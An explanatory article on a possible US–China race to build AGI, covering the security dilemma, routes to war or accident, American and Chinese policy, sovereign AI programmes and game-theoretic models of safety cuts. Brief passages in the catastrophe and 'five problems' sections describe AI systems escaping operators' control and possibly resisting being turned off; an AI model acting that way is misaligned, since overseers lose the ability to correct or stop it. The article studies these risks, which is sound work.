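# The race between countries to build artificial general intelligence, and the risk of accidents, war and escalation

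## What is an AGI arms race, and how could it end in disaster?

In an arms race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), rival states rush to build AI that can do most economically or militarily important mental work at least as well as skilled people. Each rushes mainly because the other is doing so. The rivals discussed are almost always the United States and China, though scholars disagree about whether the two are racing. The fear is that such a race could kill very large numbers of people, through an accident with the technology or a war that the competition helped to start.

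AGI has no settled definition. According to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, most definitions describe a system that performs valuable tasks at or above human level, across many subjects and with some autonomy. RAND, an American research organisation, and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned this collection of papers from six authors, who often disagree. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that it might be as far above us as we are above frogs or fieldmice. They also report that experts in a 2023 survey of 2,778 gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and that many researchers now expect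 AGI within a decade, while a few think it has already arrived.

To build such systems, a developer needs compute, the computing power used to train and run AI, which comes chiefly from specialised chips in data centres. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up a finished model. Data centres are large, expensive and hard to hide, but the weights are a file, and anyone who copies it has the model. A thief still needs compute to run the model, which is why Miles Brundage, in Kreps and colleagues, expects computing power to be the main limit on states that trail the leader. A state that rents its AI from abroad can lose access to it in a dispute, so even countries with no hope of leading have a reason to want sovereign AI, which is advanced AI that a state can build, run or control without depending on a foreign government or company.

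### Why AGI might decide the balance of power

Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, write that governments now have to face the prospect of AI that equals or beats people in nearly every field that matters to an economy or an army. Jim Mitre, who directs RAND's work on global risks, had earlier asked a US Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million programmers, all as good as the top 1 percent of human ones (*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, 2025). No rival could match such a model by hiring more programmers.

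Advocates of AGI claim more than this. Karl Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, sorts their claims into four types: military and cyber power that other states cannot defend against, defences able to stop even a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating a rival's politics.

A small lead in reaching AGI may widen instead of closing, because AGI could speed up the research that produces its successor. More than half of the experts in the 2023 survey gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. At ten times the present pace, a six-month lead would equal five years of today's progress. This is the main reason for believing in a first-mover advantage, which is whatever a state gains by reaching AGI before its rivals. In the extreme case, the gain is a decisive advantage,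 a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others.

There are good reasons to doubt that the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive advantage. The political scientist James Fearon, also in Kreps and colleagues, points out that a new idea must go through engineering, production and training before it changes warfare. Mitre cites the history of military innovation, in which adopting a technology well has mattered more than inventing it. Spies might also erase a lead by stealing the technology. But President Donald Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues), and a government that believes this will race whether or not it is true.

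### An arms race and ordinary competition

Countries compete to sell cars and solar panels without anyone fearing a war. They would keep making these products if a rival dropped out, because the customers would still be there. In an arms race, the rival is the main reason to build, and without one much of the spending would lose its purpose. A state that falls behind in arms also risks more than the lost sales a firm would face, because it may have to do what the winner tells it.

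The AI race is hard to classify because it is both commercial and military. The same model can write software for a bank and search a foreign navy's network for weaknesses, and private companies do most of the leading work. It is often impossible to tell how much a new data centre was built for commercial reasons and how much out of fear of rival countries.

### The security dilemma

Fear can drive a race even between states that want only to be left alone. In the standard account, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the steps one state takes to make itself safer often make others less safe. Britain, for example, needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could also raid any coast and cut off any rival's colonies, whatever the British intended.

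Suppose, for example, that one country trains an AI model to find and fix weaknesses in the software that runs its power grid. The model can find weaknesses in a neighbour's grid just as well. The neighbour cannot tell what the model is for, so it assumes the model is meant for attack and builds its own. That gives the first country a reason to build a stronger one.

Both sides would be better off if both held back, but this option is easy to overlook. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build one. Its author compared three cases, in which Britain builds alone, Russia builds alone, or both build and Britain has spent a good deal of money to end up no better off. He favoured building the railway, and did not mention the fourth case, in which neither side builds.

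Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether other states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, and on whether attack or defence has the advantage. He measures that advantage partly by how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. If it takes fifty cents, an extra $100 million on one side leads the other to spend $50 million, which leads the first to spend another $25 million, and the shrinking increases add up to $200 million across both sides. If it takes $1.50, the responses rise to $150 million and then $225 million, and in this calculation they keep growing without limit.

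A country's progress in AI is hard for outsiders to measure. Sarah Kreps observes that it lies in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters, with nothing like a missile to count (Kreps and colleagues). It is also unclear whether AI will favour attackers or defenders. Some analysts expect it to favour attackers, for instance by helping them invent biological weapons, while Fearon reasons that a leap in cyberattack should bring a leap in cyberdefence.

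Jervis argued that the strongest driver of the dilemma is the harm a state would suffer if it trusted a rival that then cheated. A state that could survive this can wait to see what its rival does. American opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought their country was in that position. The programme's advocates thought that if the Soviet Union got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". Similarly, anyone who expects the winner of a race to AGI to gain a decisive advantage will prefer almost any risk to coming second.

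That expectation can also lead to preventive or pre-emptive attacks. A state makes a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, for example by bombing a data centre because it might produce AGI in two years. It makes a pre-emptive attack because it believes the rival is about to strike, for example by disabling the rival's command network during a crisis for fear that its own will be hit within the hour. According to Jervis, the European powers felt strong pressure to pre-empt in 1914, since each thought that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation. Trenches and machine guns soon showed that they were wrong. Writers on AI do not always distinguish the two terms, and Brundage uses "preemptive war" for what Mueller calls preventive attack.

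### Four routes to catastrophe

An AGI race could lead to disaster most directly by making developers less careful. A developer that fears coming second has a reason to shorten testing and put off safety research, a pressure that researchers have studied with formal models. The result could be an accident as deadly as a nuclear, biological or chemical weapon, or a loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and the operators cannot correct or stop them.

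A government might instead attack a rival's AI programme to stop it from reaching AGI first. Mueller lists possible methods, from hacking and covert sabotage to killing researchers and firing missiles at data centres. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so retaliation could be far worse than the original attack.

A crisis that began over something else could also get out of hand, because machines act too fast for leaders to follow or because each side misreads the other. Brundage calls the extreme case a flash war, after the "flash crash" of May 2010. In that crash, automated selling helped to erase almost $1 trillion from American share values in less than half an hour, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025). Share prices rebounded almost at once, but deaths in a war would be permanent.

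Finally, states may fight over chips and the territory where they are made. Taiwan, which China claims as its own, makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to escalate into war.

One of these routes to disaster can lead to another. An AI accident that blacks out a city may look like an attack. Mueller notes that a war over Taiwan could put data centres on target lists even if neither government cared about AGI. A country that had just lost half its data centres would be tempted to deploy its remaining models untested. Chin describes another chain, in which an AI race leads to an authoritarian regime that mounts a cyberattack on an autonomous weapons system.

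Chin attaches no probabilities to these chains of events, and the ease of drawing them is not evidence that they are likely. For the routes that end in war, Mueller argues that the competition must give leaders a new or stronger motive to use force, and that deterrence must then fail, so that they act on that motive despite the risks. Mueller also considers the historical evidence strong that wars do not start by accident. That evidence counts against the flash war in particular, unless automation has changed the conditions it comes from.

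### Five problems for national security

Scholars of international relations were writing about AI well before 2025, but overwhelmingly, as Rendall and colleagues observe, about narrow systems that work in a single domain. In February 2025 Mitre and a RAND colleague, Joel Predd, published a paper on AGI itself that became an early point of reference for the debate in security studies. Mitre took its five problems to the Senate the following month:

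1. Wonder weapons. AGI might suddenly hand one state a weapon that upsets the military balance. Mitre's example is a "splendid first cyber strike" that leaves the victim unable to answer in kind.
2. Systemic shifts. AGI might change what wins wars in general, say by favouring forces that hide over forces that seek, or large numbers of weapons over precise ones. States that adapt well would gain, even if they had not invented anything.
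3. Empowered nonexperts. AGI might coach amateurs through the steps of making a dangerous weapon. Mitre concedes that knowing how to build one is a long way from building it, but thinks that advances in related fields are shortening the distance.
4. Artificial entities. AGI might act with enough independence to count as a player in world affairs, and in the extreme case might resist human efforts to turn it off.
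5. Instability. The pursuit of AGI might itself bring on a conflict, because governments will respond to what they believe their rivals can do and intend, and they may believe wrongly.

Only some of these problems concern an arms race. An amateur with a pathogen is dangerous even if the United States and China are on good terms. But wonder weapons and instability are closely linked, because a government that merely expects its rival to obtain such a weapon already has a motive to rush or to strike. NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of a talk by Mitre, also reports his warning that progress on one problem can make another worse. For example, a state that races ahead to escape a rival's wonder weapon alarms the rival and leaves itself less time to make its own AI safe.

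Fearon's paper in Kreps and colleagues, published that September, was in part a reply. Fearon argued that neither new weapons nor a more productive economy would let a state conquer a nuclear-armed country whose forces were properly prepared, so the fear of a rival's wonder weapons or of a systemic shift justifies less drastic action than it might seem to. Fearon worried more about individuals and small groups with biological or chemical weapons. Two other contributors disagreed about speed. Kreps saw the danger in the long period before AGI arrives, when states can only guess at each other's progress, and therefore favoured moving quickly, with states able to see each other's progress. Brundage thought the pace was itself a large part of the danger, because safety and security take care, and competitors in a hurry cut corners.

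Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, looked for ways to turn debates that had become polarized into concrete strategies. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, proposed that the United States should focus on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, rather than on winning or slowing the race.

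## Are countries in fact racing to build AGI?

The United States and China compete over AI, but the evidence that their governments are racing to build AGI is mixed. American companies are trying to build AGI as fast as they can, and their government encourages them but does not run the effort. Several Chinese companies have the same goal, but China's government has concentrated on getting AI used throughout the economy.

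### American policy

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made the bluntest official call for a race. The first of its 32 recommendations was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Manhattan Project was the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the commission used AGI to mean systems at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. Martina and Tong (2024), in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*, pointed out that the commission did not say how the government should invest the programme's money. Two months later, Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, judged that the idea had not yet had much influence on military or industrial policy.

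Some senior officials in the Biden administration had already begun to have similar fears about AGI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. Many people in Washington came to think that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever had it first would dominate. The government responded by restricting China's access to advanced chips to slow it down. This is the closest any recent policy has come to a race for AGI.

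President Trump's administration kept the language of a race but changed what counts as winning. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has "Winning the Race" on its cover and opens with Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan's official web page, *AI Action Plan*, says that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set the world's standards. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack". Another adviser, Sriram Krishnan, said the expectation of imminent AGI was harmful and had been "effectively proven wrong".

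*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) counts the plan among the calls for a race to AGI, along with the commission's report and statements by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. That seems hasty, because a country could win the race Sacks describes by selling chips and software abroad, without ever building AGI.

The administration's decisions on chips also fit Sacks's kind of race better. In 2025 it let Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the leading AI chips, resume sales of its H20 chip to China. This angered national security experts in Washington, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). The administration later allowed sales of the more powerful H200 under certain conditions. Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to make its own. But a government that expected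 the first country with AGI to dominate the world would hardly sell its main rival the means to build it. Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening of chip restrictions as a sign that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

In the autumn of 2026, Trump became readier to admit that AI carries risks, but he still judged how cautious the United States could be by comparison with China. Asked in September whether the industry should slow down, he replied that the country was "leading China in AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way (Chen, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, 2026). He also dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters,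 *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

Between these statements, on 29 September, Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is one page long, and Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that it provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", with outside evaluators and oversight by company boards, and refers vaguely to future laws. According to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for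 working with AI companies over regulating them. The accord does not commit the government to building AGI or oblige any company to slow down.

The name of the accord can mislead, because on the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence". In official American usage, the phrase now covers all AI, including simple chatbots. The "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump announced on 4 October, is a task force on AI in general, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In December, Reuters reported that the task force had given six companies until the end of the month to hire outside auditors (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026), which is oversight of companies rather than a government project to build AGI.

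The companies have stronger reasons to hurry. Basu notes that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. In a leaked share-sale prospectus, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Both companies have American competitors only months away, and would have reason to rush even if China had no AI industry.

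### Chinese policy

In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The following year Xi Jinping ordered China to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies", as quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). American technology companies and defence officials took the 2017 plan as the start of a contest. But a country can want to lead in AI, as it might in batteries or aircraft, without trying to be first to AGI.

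Later Chinese documents are mostly about putting AI to use. The AI+ Initiative, which Transformer describes as the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Its most urgent aims are to strengthen the economy and cope with demographic change. In the state newspaper *People's Daily*, China's main economic planning body compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. These inventions changed the balance of power between countries over decades, mostly in favour of those that used them best.

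China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 does mention AGI, committing the country to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer interprets this as a sign that the government has not settled on an approach. The Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a tool with many uses more than a machine that rivals the human mind. A Chinese official who speaks of AGI may therefore be promising less than an American reader assumes.

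The government's actions fit this picture. It has made no concerted move to bring the country's computing power under central control, which according to Transformer would be necessary for any serious state effort to reach AGI by the American method of training ever larger models. Many observers conclude that China prefers to be a fast follower. On this view, it can let American companies pay to discover which methods work, copy or adapt them at lower cost, and focus on spreading the results through industry. The strategy makes sense if AI is like electricity, with benefits that come mainly from widespread use, but it would be a grave mistake if the first country to reach AGI could keep the others from catching up.

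Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. Transformer argues that these companies spend far less on it than their American counterparts, and compares the roughly $2 billion Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion Microsoft alone put into OpenAI. Zhipu is a start-up, so this comparison makes the gap look especially wide. Alibaba said in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years, but American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

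Chinese researchers disagree about how to reach AGI more than American researchers do. Zhu Songchun, who leads a state-backed institute for AGI in Beijing, doubts that making language models larger will produce AGI. Zhu and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, think that true AGI must have a body and act in the physical world. If they are right, a country with more robots and factories may be better placed to build it than one with more data centres.

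It is hard to tell how much of China's restraint is a choice. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips and less capital, so they would be unwise to bet everything on scale. A government short of chips and capital would play down AGI whether or not it wanted to win a race to build it. China's policy might change if chips became plentiful, through Chinese production or American sales.

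### Who made the race story?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of China racing to superintelligence in order to dominate the world "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts as plausible that AI could one day let a leader keep its advantage indefinitely (quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*), but disputes that China is trying to gain that advantage.

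Much of the supporting evidence concerns lobbying. Transformer's article draws on a paper its author co-wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, so the two are not independent, but the cases are specific. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after a scandal over Facebook's handling of user data, warned that restricting facial recognition would put American firms behind Chinese ones. In 2024 opponents of a California bill to require safety tests said it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's comments on Trump's Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including to argue that it should be allowed to train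 models on copyrighted material.

Companies profit from the story in these examples, but it could still be true. Some people who spread it sincerely believe it, as Transformer and Rendall and colleagues both acknowledge. China has its own interests too. Chen, writing in the state-run *Global Times*, reports Chinese experts urging the United States to stop looking at AI through a "simplistic winner-takes-all lens". They may be right, but China would also gain if Washington took their advice and relaxed its limits on chips.

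There is also some evidence that China is racing. Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba among the established companies that explicitly aim at superintelligence, although the headline they cite is about AGI, not superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues, who doubt that China is racing, point readers to a report by Jared Perlo of NBC News, *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025). They also limit their claim to how China talks and behaves "in public". A government that wanted to win in secret would avoid saying so, though its data centres would be harder to hide.

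There is little public evidence that China's government is running a crash programme to beat the United States to AGI, though there is good evidence that leading Chinese companies want to build it. American politicians often treat the companies' ambitions as proof that the government has such a programme.

The two countries might still end up racing. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if it concludes that the United States is doing so. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House published the Action Plan. A Chinese participant there said the plan's first line, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is an example of the security dilemma, set off here by rhetoric alone. More recently, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count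 on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reports that fear of catastrophe has given the two governments a reason to talk and put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Trump and Xi.

### How close are the two countries?

A race is more dangerous when both sides think they could win it, so the size of the gap between them matters. The gap in capability between American and Chinese models is small. The best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, come from China and trail the strongest American models by some months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open-weight models on one independent index in early December 2026.

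A lead of a few months can be large at the present pace. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, judged by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that horizons on its tasks, most of which involve software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. If the doubling holds, a developer six months behind has a model that can handle tasks only about a third as long. That developer would reach today's frontier within half a year, but the leader would have advanced further by then.

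The gap in computing power is much wider. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. The national gap could be larger or smaller, because comparing two sites leaves out the rest of each country's computing power, including any chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

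These two measures can differ so much because methods spread more easily than chips. A Chinese laboratory can read a published paper or study how an American model behaves, then build a similar model with fewer chips, but it cannot run as many copies. That limit will matter more as AI takes over AI research, because a country with fourteen times the computing power could use far more AI systems to develop the next model. Today's lag of a few months is therefore weak evidence that China will stay close.

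### Sovereign AI in other countries

Many governments pursuing sovereign AI want to keep their access to AI if a dispute arises, and also want models that work well in their own languages. The United States has been pressing countries to choose between American and Chinese technology, according to Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025), but many would prefer to keep dealing with both.

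The European Union has one of the largest programmes. In February 2025 the European Commission announced InvestAI, which is meant to raise €200 billion, mostly from private investors. It includes €20 billion for "AI gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The data centres will be in Europe and subject to European law, but nobody in Europe makes chips that could replace Nvidia's.

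India approved a smaller programme, the IndiaAI Mission, in March 2024, with a budget of about 103.7 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years. Part of the money subsidises computing power for start-ups and researchers, most of it from Nvidia chips. Chatham House notes that India, Singapore and Malaysia all faced caps on their access to American chips under rules that the US government was then reconsidering. Its decision could have limited a programme meant to make India more independent.

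In August 2025, South Korea pledged five teams 530 billion won (about $390 million) to build Korean foundation models, the large general models on which other products run. Two months later, Nvidia agreed to supply the country's government and companies with more than 260,000 chips. South Korea has more bargaining power than most buyers because its companies make much of the specialised memory that Nvidia's chips need.

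In the Gulf, money is less of a constraint. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are each building an AI industry in the hope of leading the region, according to the Middle East Institute. In May 2025 the Emirates and the United States announced a campus of data centres in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts of power, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. Nobody has published a full budget. The campus depends on American export licences, and American companies are to run much of it, so the Emirates will host a great deal of AI without fully controlling it.

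All four programmes reduce a country's dependence on foreign AI services, but not on foreign chips. A country that owns its data centres and trains its own models no longer has to fear that a foreign company will switch off a service. But AI chips go out of date within a few years, and the country must then buy more from a foreign supplier, often with the American government's approval. These states are mainly customers in the contest between the two leaders, and the sellers can use that dependence against them.

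### Five races instead of one

If governments want such different things from AI, the image of a single race with one finishing line may be wrong. In 2025 Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, and Jim Mitre of RAND distinguished five races, which Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, sets out as follows:

1. A technology race to develop AGI.
2. A race to adopt AI throughout the national economy.
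3. An international race to dominate the global AI ecosystem, meaning the chips, models and standards that other countries use.
4. A race to apply AI in the armed forces and intelligence services.
5. An effort to avoid a race to the bottom on safety that ends in a large-scale disaster.

People often disagree about whether there is a race because they are talking about different items on this list. The 2024 commission wanted to win the first. Sacks means the third, and China's AI+ Initiative is mostly about the second. The fifth differs from the others because one country cannot win it alone. If a Chinese AI system brought down banks around the world, American banks would suffer too, however careful American developers had been.

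Brian Jackson, also of RAND, follows the political scientist Jeffrey Ding in distinguishing the sprint to build an advanced system from the marathon of putting it to use. He thinks most of the gains will come from the marathon, which talk of a sprint to AGI overlooks. The benefits arrive over years, as do the harms from accidents and misuse, and what matters is the net benefit. Jackson expects such accidents to be common, because companies will be adding unpredictable AI agents to power grids, banks and other systems that are already too complicated for anyone to foresee every failure.

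Suppose one country reaches AGI first and gains $100 billion a year from it, but loses $40 billion a year to accidents, for a net gain of $60 billion. A second country gets there two years later and gains the same $100 billion, but loses only $10 billion a year because it has taken more care, for a net gain of $90 billion. Six years after the first country began, each has accumulated $360 billion, and from then on the second country is ahead. On this reasoning, even a government that cares only about winning has reason to spend on safety and on recovery from accidents.

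The example assumes that the first country's lead does not grow. If AGI speeds up AI research, the first country's gains might rise faster than its losses. And if its lead became decisive, the first country could stop the second from ever catching up.

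## Why would rivals who fear a disaster still cut safety?

A country acting alone might decide that caution is worthwhile in the long run. In a race, its best choice also depends on what its rival does, so two governments that both fear an accident can each have good reason to cut safety. Researchers study this problem with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They look mainly for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that can be bad for every player even though none can gain by changing only its own.

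### A race between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) introduced the model that most later ones build on. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

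The winner then switches on its AI. Its safety level is its chance of success, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The value a team places on a rival's success depends on what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, which ranges from 0, when the team does not mind who wins, to 1, when it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

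Suppose there are two teams, enmity is 1 and the maximum capability is 1. Neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. If both start from complete safety, a team that lowers its safety level by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by one percentage point, for an expected gain of 0.01. It also adds a 1% risk of disaster if it wins, which happens about half the time, so its expected loss is only 0.005. The other team has the same incentive. As safety falls, winning becomes less valuable because it more often ends in disaster. Once both teams reach a safety level of 0.5, neither gains by cutting further, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

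With five teams, the chance of disaster is 80%. Each team now expects to win only a fifth of the time, so its own carelessness is less likely to matter, while extra speed is worth as much as before. Reducing enmity lowers the risk. If enmity between two teams is 0.5, neither team gains from even a small cut to safety, and the chance of disaster is zero.

### What rivals know about each other

Those results are for teams that know nothing about anyone's capability. Knowledge usually makes the race more dangerous. For two teams, the formulas in Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

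| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, maximum capability 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, maximum capability 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team cuts safety to compensate when it knows it is weak, or to stay ahead when it sees a rival close behind. When capabilities are secret, a reckless winner is likely only if every team is weak. When capabilities are public, a reckless winner is likely whenever the top two teams are close. Raising the maximum capability always reduces the danger, because skill then matters more relative to risk-taking.

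Adding teams to a race almost always increases the danger. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals.

In this model the team with the highest score always wins, but research also depends on luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) therefore lets the weaker of two states win sometimes. The more "decisive" the race, the less often this happens. A state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's has a 52% chance of winning at a decisiveness of 1, 65% at 6 and 88% at 20.

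Higher decisiveness usually means more danger, because each cut in safety adds more to a state's chance of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. In the main example, public knowledge of both states' capabilities is safer than secrecy up to a decisiveness of about 6, and more dangerous above it. When decisiveness is low and luck matters a great deal, a state that sees it is far behind gives up, and close rivals gain little by cutting safety. When decisiveness is high, a small lead settles the race, so close rivals who can see each other's capabilities drop their precautions.

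Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with two Cold War cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", but he offered no proof. The US Air Force believed the United States was far behind, and the country rushed to build long-range missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. In the second case, the public launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957 showed that the two countries were close, and the first American satellite followed within four months. Both cases fit the model, but they show that states sped up, not that they cut safety.

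The atomic bomb is a better illustration of decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists still published important results on fission. By 1942, American and British officials were much surer of what to build, and the work became secret and hurried. If AGI follows the same course, openness between rivals would help early in the race and do harm near the end. Today's race is fairly open, since anyone can compare the leading American and Chinese models and see that they are months apart. By this reasoning, this is dangerous if a lead of a few months would decide the race, and fairly safe otherwise.

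### Two countries and a shared disaster

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each make a single choice, without knowing what the other has chosen. Each can develop AGI at a normal pace or race by giving up some work on reducing risks. Exactly one country gets AGI first and receives a benefit, A. The other receives a smaller benefit, B, from adopting the technology later.

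If both countries race, or neither does, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one races, the slower country's chance falls below 50%, to x. If either country races, both face an expected harm, c, from misuse, loss of control or conflict, whoever wins. For example, a 10% chance of a disaster with a harm of 300 gives a c of 30.

Take A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3. One country's payoffs are then:

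| | Formula | If c = 10 | If c = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.5A + 0.5B | 60 | 60 |
| It races alone | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 66 | 46 |
| Only its rival races | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 34 | 14 |
| Both race | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 50 | 30 |

Before counting the cost, a country gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) by racing alone, which is 0.2 × 80, or 16. If c is 10, this gain is larger than the cost. A country that races then gets 66 instead of 60 if its rival holds back, and 50 instead of 34 if its rival races. Each country therefore races whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with 50 when they could have had 60. This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story of two suspects who each do better by informing on the other, although they would both do better if neither informed.

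If c is 30, racing alone yields only 46, so a country that trusts its rival to hold back should hold back too. But mutual racing is also stable, because a country whose rival races loses c whatever it does and gains 16 by racing too. Game theorists call this a coordination game, and the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do. A country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 53% likely to do the same (16 divided by 30). If c were 160, the threshold would fall to 10%. A worse disaster therefore reduces the trust a country needs in order to hold back, but does not guarantee that it will.

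Much of the disagreement over whether an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma is about the payoffs. *The Manhattan Trap* rates the dangers of a race to superintelligence so high that it treats the race as a "trust dilemma", with the same two stable outcomes as the coordination game. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gets a prisoner's dilemma because it measures a state's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. That formula leaves out the harm from a disaster, so slowing down for safety can only count as a loss. Rendall and colleagues fear that real officials might reason similarly and accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

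Things other than fear of disaster can also make restraint possible. Suppose c stays at 10, but the country that comes second gets 60 instead of 20, perhaps because the winner has agreed to share the technology. The gain from racing alone drops from 16 to 8, and mutual restraint becomes stable. It also becomes stable if racing does little to improve a country's chance of being first. If x is 0.45 and coming second is again worth 20, the gain is only 4.

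### When the countries can choose again

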